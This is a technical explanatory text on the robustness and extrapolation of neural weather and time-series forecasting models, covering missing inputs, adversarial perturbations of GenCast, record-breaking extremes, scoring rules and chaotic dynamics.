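A network usually needs a number for every input, so software often fills a gap with a default value. Suppose a model predicts electricity demand from the date and the temperature. The thermometer fails one July afternoon, and the software enters 0 °C. The training data contain many July days and many days at 0 °C, but no July day at 0 °C, so the combination lies outside the support. The model may forecast the heating demand of a winter day. Filling the gap with the yearly average of 10 °C creates a milder version of the same problem.

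The false reading would pass a range check, which compares each input only with its own limits. With two inputs, these limits form a rectangle, and the training data may fill only a small part of it. For example, the readings of two neighbouring thermometers might have a correlation of 0.95. If one reading is two standard deviations above its average and the other is two below, neither is unusual on its own. But the pair's Mahalanobis distance from the average, which accounts for the correlation, is about 12.6, compared with only 2.0 when both readings are two standard deviations above average.

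Values in the wrong units can also pass a range check. If a thermometer starts reporting in Fahrenheit, a mild day of 20 °C becomes 68, which an upper limit of 45 catches. But a freezing day of 0 °C becomes 32, which passes the check and looks like summer heat.

Filling a gap with the last reading before it is often a better default, but it can produce patterns that never occur in the training data. Windmann and colleagues filled their gaps this way, and PatchTST's error on the traffic data still rose by 68%. In a long gap, this method holds the readings at all 862 sensors constant for up to two days, whereas real traffic rises and falls every day.

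Developers can prepare a network for gaps by replacing some training values with the default and adding an input that marks which values are missing. The network can then learn the conditional mean for records with that kind of gap. This works less well if real gaps occur under particular conditions. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a power grid emergency, in which monitoring loses samples mostly around the critical moment. Training data with randomly placed gaps would include few such cases.

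### Changes chosen to mislead

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) studied GenCast, a Google weather model that starts from more than five million values describing the atmosphere, compared with the 1,000 inputs in the linear example. In a linear model with five million equal weights, aligned changes could move the prediction over 2,200 times as far as random ones. GenCast isn't linear, but the figure suggests how much small changes to its inputs could add up.

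The researchers chose 100 populous places and a random date in 2022 for each. They altered the atmospheric data from two days earlier so that GenCast would falsely predict extreme wind, temperature or rain. They limited the increase in noise to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the usual gap between a short-range forecast and the atmospheric state that weather centres later estimate.

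At this limit, the changes raised the median of five GenCast forecasts by an average of 24.6 °C for temperature, 30.7 metres per second for wind and 221 millimetres for rain over 12 hours. A third of the limit was enough to produce a false temperature or wind extreme, and less than a fifth was enough for rain. In separate tests, Imgrund and colleagues concealed real events, for example by moving the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans.

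The limit applies to the standard deviation of the changes over the whole globe, so individual changes can be larger. Changes confined to 1% of the grid points could be ten times as large. The researchers also tried to detect the changes with a statistical test for extra noise, which succeeded in about 3% of cases for wind and temperature and 0.2% for rain. They call this the best case for the defender because the test assumes perfect knowledge of the normal noise. But it measures only the total amount of noise, and a test for changes clustered around one place might do better.

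A real attack would also be harder than the experiment. Imgrund and colleagues assumed full access to the model's weights, which the developers of many leading weather models publish. But they altered the finished estimate of the atmosphere, whereas an attacker would have to alter some of the many observations that weather centres combine to make that estimate. Forecasts are also updated regularly, so the attacker would probably have to keep altering observations.

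*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares random noise with deliberately chosen changes in the starting data of another weather model, FourCastNet. The average of many forecasts made with random noise stayed close to the original forecast, while chosen changes made a 24-hour forecast resemble a false target more closely than the actual weather. These results are hard to compare directly, because averaging cancels much of the effect of random noise, and the chosen changes in this test had no size limit. Arif and colleagues accept that a meteorologist could easily notice those changes. They also found that smoother changes to the temperature in a single region could alter the forecast there.

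The real atmosphere amplifies small differences (see "Forecasting chaotic systems"), so a large response to a small change is not always an error. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) separates changes that reflect plausible variations in the atmosphere from changes that exploit artefacts of the model. One way to tell them apart would be to run a physics-based model from the same altered data. A rise of 24.6 °C within two days from such slight changes looks like an artefact, but confirming that would require this comparison.

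### What the defences cost

Range checks barely reduce accuracy and catch gross faults, so there is little reason to omit them. Weather centres also check whether observations agree with their neighbours and with earlier values. According to Imgrund and colleagues, these checks are insufficient against subtle changes because they are designed for natural errors. Forecasters could compare every extreme forecast with a physics-based model, but they would miss an attack that hides a storm, because the altered forecast would not be extreme. The section "Whether uncertainty estimates warn of failure" covers methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

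Training on corrupted inputs makes a network rely less on readings that may be wrong, which can make it less accurate when those readings are correct. Suppose the courier's distances are spread evenly between 0 and 40 kilometres, and a fault adds random errors of 10 kilometres to the recorded distance. A linear model trained on undamaged records learns the true slope of 1.5 minutes per kilometre, while one trained on the damaged records learns about 0.86.

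| Training records | Mean squared error on undamaged records | Mean squared error on damaged records |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 25 | 250 |
| Damaged | 80 | 154 |

In Windmann and colleagues' experiments, the loss of accuracy on undamaged inputs was often much smaller. Adversarial training, which uses small changes chosen to raise the training loss, reduced the average error under the worst fault by about 9% on the Beijing data and 6% on the turbine data. It raised the error on undamaged inputs by about 1% on the Beijing data and lowered it slightly on the turbine data. Adding random noise during training raised the error on undamaged Beijing data by 8%. The researchers had chosen the training settings by accuracy on undamaged data, which favours versions that lose little of that accuracy. When they chose by accuracy on damaged data instead, the increase from random noise was 11%.

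None of the methods helped in every case. Training PatchTST on simulated faults of other kinds reduced its error under the worst fault on traffic data from 0.759 to 0.681, below ModernTCN's 0.728, but had almost no effect on the transformer data. RevIN, which rescales each input window by its own average and spread, reduced the error on undamaged traffic data by 0.063 but increased the error under the worst fault by 0.071. This may be because a fault distorts the average and spread, and so affects the whole window.

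Smoothing leaves the network as it is and averages its predictions over many noisy copies of the input, as *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) describes:

ḡ(x) = (1/N) Σ g(x + εᵢ)

where the εᵢ are random. This softens sharp local jumps, but it does nothing for the linear model with 1,000 weights, because the noise averages out and leaves the same weights. It can also introduce errors where the true relation is curved. If g(x) = x² is exactly right and the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed prediction is x² + σ², which is always too high. In Windmann and colleagues' tests, a version of smoothing that discards the most extreme predictions raised the average error on undamaged inputs by at most 0.011. But other methods did more to limit the effect of faults on the Beijing, turbine and traffic data.

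Developers can also limit a network's Lipschitz constant during training to guarantee that no input change below a stated size will move the prediction by more than a stated amount. Zhang and Frank (2026) write in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* that the use of smoothing to obtain such guarantees for regressors is under-explored, and Imgrund and colleagues say that no weather model with such a guarantee is available yet. Stability alone doesn't make a network useful, because one that always predicts the same number has a Lipschitz constant of zero. If the courier limited its network to 1 minute per kilometre, a distance error of 2 kilometres would move the prediction by at most 2 minutes instead of 3, but the mean squared error on undamaged records would rise from 25 to at least 58.

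## Forecasting record-breaking weather

Weather models often have to predict values outside their training data, because a local record for heat, cold or wind falls somewhere almost every day. Neural networks now match or beat leading physics-based models on average accuracy. Most of them learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the past atmosphere that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physical model, usually using data from 1979 onward. A physics-based model solves equations that still hold when a record is broken, but a network has no local training examples beyond the record. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reached conflicting conclusions about whether this prevents networks from forecasting unprecedented weather.

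### Cyclones missing from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong storms from the training data so that such storms would be new to the networks. They used FourCastNet, which predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step to forecast further ahead. They prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights.

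The test used 20 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all in Category 5, the strongest class. Lower pressure at the centre means a stronger storm. In ERA5, a central pressure of 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly marks the start of Category 3, and 970 hPa the start of Category 5.

| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Storms intensify, but not quite enough |
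| Random | A quarter of the samples, but no strong cyclones | About as good as Full |
| No strong cyclones | All samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter | Storms stay far too weak |
| None in the Western Pacific | Such samples in that basin only | Storms there intensify, but less accurately than with Full |
| None in the North Atlantic | Such samples in that basin only | Storms there intensify, but less accurately than with Full |

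In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour within a day. Networks trained on the full or random data forecast this intensification about a day late, and in nearly all their forecasts the pressure fell below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then slowly recovered, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

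The results for all 20 storms were similar. When a forecast began with a weak storm, the networks trained without strong cyclones had some skill for about a day, until the real storm neared 988 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. This resembles the drift towards familiar values in image networks (see "What networks predict far from their training data"), but the mechanism may be different, since Sun and colleagues didn't examine the features inside the networks.

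Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms. The smaller training set doesn't explain the failure, since the random version was just as small. A lack of physical consistency doesn't explain it either. In real cyclones, the wind and pressure fields balance each other in a known way, but the forecasts broke this balance near the centre even when the networks had trained on the full data.

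The training data for these networks also included low pressure, since it still contained many deep storms from the middle latitudes. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain in an article for SIAM News that low pressure and high winds are closely linked in the tropics, but much less so in the middle latitudes. The combination was therefore new to the networks, even though their training data contained each value.

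Part of the failure may come from how the researchers filtered the data. Training required two future steps, so they also removed the two samples before each strong one. Suppose half of all storms at 990 hPa deepen to 984 in the next six hours and the other half weaken to 992. The average is 988, but after filtering only the weakening storms remain, and their average is 992. A network that learned the filtered data perfectly would predict that storms stop strengthening near the threshold. This concept shift, caused by the filter, is probably much smaller for a real record, because few past storms came close to one. Forecasts may therefore level off more sharply in the experiment than they would at a real record.

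However, the filter can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues also applied it to one ocean basin at a time. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms still forecast that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 test storms in that basin, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Strong storms in other basins must have supplied most of the missing information. The Western Pacific accounts for about 51% of the samples removed worldwide and the North Atlantic for about 9%, so removing strong storms from either basin alone still left many to learn from.

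Sun and colleagues expect other models to have the same limitation because those models learn in much the same way. But they tested only FourCastNet, partly because it takes relatively little computation to train, though each network still needed about a week on four graphics processors. Some evidence suggests that its architecture, AFNO, extrapolates particularly badly. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) examined how a changed climate would alter the storm that struck California's Oroville Dam in 2017. Compared with a physics-based simulation, AFNO and a related architecture, SFNO, lost almost the entire effect of the change within 24 hours. Newer models may therefore do better than FourCastNet, but measuring by how much would require a similar experiment with one of them.

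### Rain that had fallen elsewhere

The partial success across ocean basins may explain why networks forecast some local records well. In 2024, Dubai had roughly twice as much rain as the highest amount for its region in the training data. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that the networks GraphCast (Google) and AIFS (ECMWF) forecast the rain up to eight days ahead. The researchers who studied the event attribute these forecasts to similar storms in other regions of the training data and call such transfer between regions "translocation".

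This explanation fits the basin experiment, but one well-forecast event can't confirm it. A direct test would be to remove the similar storms from the training data, retrain the models and see whether they still forecast the rain. But it would be hard to know which storms to remove, because the deep storms of the middle latitudes resembled cyclones in pressure and still did not help FourCastNet.

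### Records in 2018 and 2020

Because individual storms can support either side of the dispute, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every record over land outside Antarctica in two test years. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in each grid cell, which is about 28 kilometres wide at the equator. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These figures count every grid cell and time separately, so a single heatwave can contribute thousands.

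Over all weather in 2020, the neural networks GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi generally had lower errors than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest error at almost every lead time (the interval between a forecast and the weather it predicts). Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The results for 2018 were similar.

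The networks also predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the actual ones were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, while HRES's error grew much less, and hardly at all for cold records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks' forecasts have an implicit cap near the most extreme values in the training data.

The test records were defined relative to 1979–2017, but some models were trained on more recent data. The version of GraphCast used for 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, which may already have included values as extreme as some of the records. An operational version was trained further on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, which included the test year, and still understated the records. This suggests that a network can understate extremes even when its training data includes them, although the extra training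 was brief and may have had little effect on such rare cases.

In Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, calls the results a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved, points out that the three networks belong to an older generation that produces only one forecast for each occasion.

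### Why even a perfect forecast understates extremes

Those older networks learn by minimising squared error, so they approximate the conditional mean. Even a perfect conditional mean will, on average, understate the outcomes in cases selected because their outcomes were extreme.

Suppose an outcome Y is the sum of a predictable part S and an unpredictable part N, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. The best forecast under squared error is S, because N averages zero whatever S is. Among cases where Y turned out to be 3, S and N each average 1.5, because they have the same distribution and must add up to 3. The best forecast therefore averages only 1.5 when the outcome is 3, and 2 when the outcome is 4.

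The forecast is too low by 1.5 in the first group and by 2 in the second, so the error grows linearly with the outcome. Zhang and colleagues attribute a very similar pattern to a cap, but there is no cap here. S can take any value, and the forecaster knows the true relation everywhere. If we instead select cases where the forecast was 2, the outcomes also average 2, and the bias disappears.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, give a more general argument. Let μ be the ideal mean forecast given the available information, and let u be a threshold that the outcome may or may not exceed. The average error among the cases that exceed it is

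μ − E(Y | Y > u) < 0

This difference is negative because the selection keeps only the higher outcomes, while μ averages over all of them. Raising u makes the difference more negative or leaves it unchanged. This holds for a fixed forecast situation, so a curve that pools many places and dates may not follow this pattern exactly.

Selecting cases by outcome can also reward bad forecasts. If a forecaster in the example predicts 2S instead of S, the overall RMSE rises from 1 to about 1.41. But for outcomes of 4, the RMSE falls from about 2.12 to 1.41, and the average forecast is exactly 4. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) names this problem and explains that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that even well-calibrated forecasts appear too mild when judged this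 way.

To avoid the dilemma, Zhang and colleagues selected the cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had the lower error, although there were far fewer cases. HRES also did better at separating records from other weather, a measure that counts false alarms as well as misses.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object to comparing a conditional mean with HRES at all. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so it doesn't average over possibilities. They argue that evaluating forecasts only on record-breaking events favours a single simulation.

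The simple example suggests that selection explains why errors grow with the record margin, but not why HRES was more accurate on the same records. A single simulation could be S + N′, where N′ is a new random draw independent of the real N. When the outcome is 4, this forecast also averages 2, and its RMSE is about 2.35, worse than the 2.12 of the perfect mean. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's other simulations in more than 80% of heat records. If HRES were another random draw from a well-calibrated ensemble, this share would be closer to half. It must differ in some other way, for example by containing more local detail or by sharing errors with the data used to check it.

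The selection effect should also be small when forecasts are good. If N has a variance of 0.1, the perfect forecast averages about 3.6 when the outcome is 4. Yet Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap between the networks and HRES at short lead times, when much less of the weather is unpredictable.

The argument weakens the inference that growing underprediction reveals a cap, but it can't explain why the FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones did so much worse than the others. All 25 networks minimised the same loss, and Sun and colleagues tested them on the same storms from the same starting conditions, so only the training data differed. The selection effect would make even an ideal forecast too weak, and may account for some of the bias in the networks trained on the full data.

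### The choice of reference data

HRES's advantage may also come from the data used to measure the errors. Nobody has an exact record of the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers use an estimate. Zhang and colleagues compared most of the networks with ERA5, but they compared HRES with HRES-fc0, ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere at the moment each HRES forecast begins. This is common practice because a model trained on one dataset inherits its peculiarities, but it means that HRES and most of the networks were measured against different targets.

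Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table shows the RMSE of two-day forecasts against each dataset for the same record-breaking events in ERA5.

| Type of record | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against HRES-fc0 | GraphCast, against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
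| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For heat and cold, GraphCast was more accurate than HRES when evaluated against ERA5, but less accurate when evaluated against HRES-fc0. Pangu-Weather and FuXi showed the same reversal. The reversal also appears in the errors over all temperatures, so it isn't specific to extremes. For wind, HRES was more accurate on observed records with either dataset as the reference.

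The reversal also appears in the check that selects cases by forecast. In the 1,716 cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast a heat record, GraphCast had the lower RMSE against ERA5 (1.07 °C compared with 1.31 °C), but HRES had the lower RMSE against HRES-fc0 (0.90 °C compared with 1.09 °C). Zhang and colleagues' version of the check used only HRES-fc0. For wind records that both models forecast, the networks did better against ERA5, and the results against HRES-fc0 were mixed.

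The evidence that networks forecast record temperatures worse than HRES is therefore weak. The evidence for wind is stronger, but it depends on selecting only cases where a record occurred. One would also expect a network that averages over possible storms to forecast record winds worse. If a gust front could hit either of two towns, the conditional mean puts a moderate wind over both, while a single simulation puts a strong wind over one.

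### Scoring forecasts of possible records

An ensemble forecast gives a range of possible outcomes rather than only their average. ECMWF has long run about 50 physics-based simulations from slightly different starting conditions, and newer neural networks also produce sets of forecasts. If 10 of 50 simulations exceed the old record, the estimated probability of breaking it is 20%, even if the average of all 50 is well below the record.

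To judge such forecasts without the forecaster's dilemma, researchers need a score that concentrates on extremes but still includes every case. Van Velthoven and colleagues and Wessel and colleagues both use the threshold-weighted CRPS. For a threshold u, such as the old record, and an outcome x, it is

∫ from u to ∞ of (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome x will be at most z, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x was at most z and 0 otherwise. The ordinary CRPS adds up the same squared differences over all values of z. The weighted version leaves out the differences for z below u, but it still penalises a forecast that gave a high probability to a record that didn't occur.

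Suppose the old record is 40 °C. Among days that the forecaster can't tell apart beforehand, one in five reaches 43 °C and the rest reach 38 °C.

| Forecast | Score at 43 °C | Score at 38 °C | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 39 °C | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 80% chance of 39 °C, 20% chance of 42 °C | 2.28 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Certainly 42 °C | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

Lower scores are better. Over all days, the second forecast is the best because its probability of a record is correct. The third scores best on record days but is by far the worst over all days.

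### Probabilistic forecasts of heat, cold and wind

Wessel and colleagues tested two such networks, an operational version of GenCast and its successor WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. For records, they also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not). Three days ahead, the Brier score of WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better. Both networks also scored better than the ensemble at every other lead time, up to five days.

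Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble. For WeatherNext 2 the share was 9% to 17%, and for GenCast 11% to 21%. During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London exceeded every ECMWF member's forecast even 12 hours ahead, while the networks still assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

Much of this difference came from a systematic fault in the ECMWF ensemble. Wessel and colleagues corrected each grid cell with a standard statistical method fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, which reduced the share of missed records to between 9% and 16%. But the corrected ensemble's Brier score for forecasts three days ahead was only 14% better than the original's, so the networks kept an advantage.

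Wessel and colleagues' main results use HRES-fc0, on which both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast had trained. The networks' advantage over the ECMWF ensemble was inconsistent when measured against ERA5, and the ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The two datasets often differ on whether a record occurred. HRES-fc0 contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. The researchers therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. On these measurements, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the ECMWF ensemble's after 72 hours and 19% better after 84 hours, and GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. The station data are the strongest support for their conclusion, because neither network had trained directly on them.

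The records in these results are relative to 1979–2017, but the WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 probably come from a version trained on data up to 2021, so some of the records may be less extreme than values in its training data. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, but they show that any such limits didn't make the networks worse than the operational physics-based ensemble at forecasting record heat in 2022.

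Van Velthoven and colleagues instead defined records as values more extreme than any from 1979–2021, a period that covers the training data of all four networks they tested. They evaluated WeatherNext 2, a smaller version of GenCast, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast on heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, two to ten days ahead. They also moved the thresholds beyond the old records in steps of the local standard deviation of yearly extremes.

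In two-day forecasts, with the threshold set at the old record, the networks' threshold-weighted scores against ERA5 were 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. For wind, three of the networks scored 16% to 19% better, but the small GenCast scored 29% worse. These advantages all shrank at longer lead times.

With the threshold two standard deviations beyond the old record, the advantage for heat grew to between 55% and 62%. But only 28 cases in the year were that hot, and several may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the advantage came from cases in which no such heat occurred. The ECMWF ensemble predicted this extreme heat more than eight times as often as ERA5 recorded it, so a forecast could score better by giving fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases where the heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than ECMWF's. Comparing only those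 cases favours an ensemble that predicts extreme heat too often, but the result still leaves little direct evidence that the networks forecast the most extreme heat well.

The finding that the ECMWF ensemble predicts extreme heat too often seems to contradict Wessel and colleagues, who found that it predicts records too rarely, but they used HRES-fc0 and a lower threshold. A small difference between two datasets can greatly change how often rare events occur. In a normal distribution, about 0.13% of values are more than three standard deviations above the mean. If every value rises by one standard deviation, 2.3% exceed the same threshold, about 17 times as many.

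The evidence on extreme cold is better. All four networks outperformed ECMWF in the 203 cases where cold two standard deviations beyond the record occurred. WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted score in those cases was 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for ECMWF. For wind two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were better than ECMWF two days ahead but about 5% worse ten days ahead.

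When Van Velthoven and colleagues used HRES-fc0, three of the four networks generally lost their advantage for heat near the old record but mostly regained it at higher thresholds. WeatherNext 2, which had trained on HRES-fc0, kept its advantage near the record. Anyone claiming that one system forecasts records better therefore needs to state which data define the old record, which data show whether it was broken, and which data are used to measure the error.

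### Better cyclone tracks, but weak winds

The newer networks predict a tropical cyclone's path much better than its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested them on 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They scored the tracks by turning each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and checking how much probability it assigned to the storm's actual position. WeatherNext 2 did better than the ECMWF ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough data for this test, and an operational version of GenCast did so on 78%.

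Both networks predicted peak winds that were too weak at short and medium lead times, while the ECMWF ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The researchers chose the storms because they had become strong, so even a perfect ensemble would look too weak on average. But the ECMWF ensemble forecast the same storms, so this selection alone does not explain the difference.

The training data may be part of the reason. ERA5 understates the highest winds in cyclones. Both networks learned first from ERA5 and then from HRES-fc0, in which cyclones are stronger, but the storms they predicted remained closer in strength to those in ERA5. Even a network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would predict cyclone winds that are too weak, without any failure to extrapolate.

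Although their winds were weak, the forecast storms were physically realistic in at least one respect. Stronger winds went with lower pressure almost as closely as in HRES-fc0, with rank correlations of −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 for HRES-fc0. Rank correlation measures only how consistently wind increases as pressure decreases, so the wind at a given pressure could still be wrong.

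Chalumeau and colleagues also cite a contrary result from TCBench, another cyclone test, in which an American physics-based ensemble had better track scores than the networks. The two studies used different models, storms and scoring methods. Neither repeats Sun and colleagues' experiment, because the newer networks had strong cyclones in their training data. Accurate track forecasts are also weak evidence of extrapolation, because large-scale winds mostly determine where a cyclone goes. Even the FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones predicted the tracks about as well as the others.

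### Whether a record is new to the network

A temperature that sets a local record may be common in the data of a network trained on the whole world. When Britain first reached 40 °C in July 2022, the training data already contained many days that hot in other countries. The records in these studies are also specific to a calendar month, so a January day of 20 °C could break a record in a place that reaches 35 °C every July. The combination of place, season and temperature is new, but the network may have learned from other places and months how similar air behaves.

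Conversely, an unusual arrangement of winds and moisture may lie far from anything in the training data without breaking a record for temperature or wind. The number of records a model forecasts well is therefore only an indirect measure of how well it extrapolates, though it is useful to someone planning for a heatwave. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing an event with weather around the world to find cases with similar dynamics.

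Networks can produce some events more extreme than their training examples. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a network that generates sequences of rainfall. The researchers removed the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data. They then gave the network the initial rainfall of each removed storm and an instruction to generate an extreme one. Many of the 32 versions of each storm went beyond the boundary of the training data. But a forecasting model doesn't get such an instruction and has to predict whether a storm will be extreme.

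If the training data contain no similar event, developers can add simulated ones from a physics-based model. Sun and colleagues note that simulations can produce physically plausible storms stronger than any on record. The difficulty is fitting such storms into a realistic global atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues also suggest adding simulated records to the training data or combining networks with physical equations.

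Forecasters can also use a network to forecast the large-scale weather and a physics-based model to forecast the local extreme. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers fed large-scale forecasts from the network Pangu-Weather into a regional physics-based model. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, this gave useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the large-scale forecasts came from a physics-based model.

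## Forecasting chaotic systems

A forecasting model can fail even in ordinary weather because the atmosphere is chaotic. Small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is no longer accurate. This limits even a model that reproduces the atmosphere's dynamics exactly, and a neural network adds its own errors.

### The forecast horizon

Take two copies of a system that start a tiny distance δ(0) apart and are δ(t) apart after time t. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average exponential rate at which they separate:

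λ = lim (1/t) · ln(δ(t) / δ(0))

where t is long and δ(0) is small enough for the two copies to stay close throughout. In a chaotic system λ is positive, and a small error grows roughly as δ(0)·e^(λt). If a user can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast is useful until δ(0)·e^(λt) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

t ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ / δ(0))

The time 1/λ, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7, is called the Lyapunov time.

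The rule x → 4x(1 − x) from the first section is the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), with r = 4. One step multiplies a small error by |4 − 8x|, which can be anything from 0 to 4. To find the average rate, write x as sin²θ. Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

so each step doubles θ, and any error in θ doubles with it. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. An error of one part in a million becomes as large as the values themselves after ln(1,000,000) / ln 2 steps, or about 20.

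For example, two runs of the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x) that start at 0.3 and 0.300001 reach 0.0434 and 0.0430 after 10 steps, 0.177 and 0.151 after 15, and 0.94 and 0.03 after 20. The number of steps that can be forecast depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so measuring the start a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten steps.

A network's own errors grow in the same way. If it starts with an error e₀ in θ and adds a new error of up to ε at every step, the error after n steps is at most

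eₙ = 2ⁿ·e₀ + (2ⁿ − 1)·ε

If the starting error e₀ is one part in a million and the model error ε is one part in a thousand, the forecast lasts about 10 steps, and a perfect model would extend it to 20. If ε is also one part in a million, a perfect model would add only one step. Developers who know the system's true rule can measure this gain by running the rule and the network from the same imperfect start and comparing how long each forecast lasts.

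### What happens in a rollout

To forecast more than one step ahead, most networks, including FourCastNet, use each prediction as the next input. This is called a rollout. The network was trained on real states, but after the first step its inputs are its own slightly wrong predictions. These inputs can therefore drift outside the support of the training data.

The forecast can diverge. The logistic map never produces a value above 1, but a network might predict 1.001. If it has learned the parabola exactly and continues it outside the training range, its next predictions are −0.004, −0.016 and −0.065, and by the seventh step it predicts about −818. A ReLU network that continues in a straight line with a slope of 4 below zero would also diverge, but more slowly. Restricting the output to values between 0 and 1 would prevent this.

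A forecast can also settle into a pattern that the real system doesn't have. Suppose a network learns 3.83x(1 − x) instead of 4x(1 − x). Its one-step predictions have an R² of about 0.995 on data from the true system. In a long rollout, though, it ends up cycling through 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957, whereas the true system almost never repeats itself.

Squared-error loss causes blurring in long-range forecasts. Over a long run, the values of the logistic map have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.125. Far beyond the forecast horizon, a forecast made with the true rule is effectively unrelated to the outcome, so its mean squared error is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. Always predicting 0.5 gives an error of only 0.125. A network that learns to minimise squared error that far ahead will therefore predict a flat line, even though the real system never stays near 0.5.

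### Short-term accuracy and long-run statistics

In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) reject squared error as a test of whether a model has captured a chaotic system, because even a perfect model soon has a large error and squared error doesn't measure long-run behaviour. They instead compare how much time the real and simulated systems spend in each region of possible states. They also compare the Lyapunov exponents, which would reveal the fault in the network that repeats three values. That network's largest exponent is negative because nearby starting points converge on the same cycle.

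Good long-run statistics don't guarantee a good forecast either. A model that picks a random value from the past record of the logistic map will get the long-run distribution right but will be useless for predicting the next step. A climate scientist studying how often heatwaves occur needs the long-run statistics, while someone planning a harvest needs next week's weather, so a developer has to test long-run statistics and short-term forecasts separately.

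### The butterfly effect in weather models

In the atmosphere, errors at the scale of a thundercloud grow much faster than errors at the scale of a large storm system. The horizon formula assumes instead that small errors grow at the same rate however small they are, which would let better measurements extend forecasts without limit. Suppose an error's last doubling, to the largest size a user can tolerate, takes one day, the doubling before that takes half a day, the one before that a quarter of a day, and so on. The error then reaches that size in less than 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 days, however small it was at the start.

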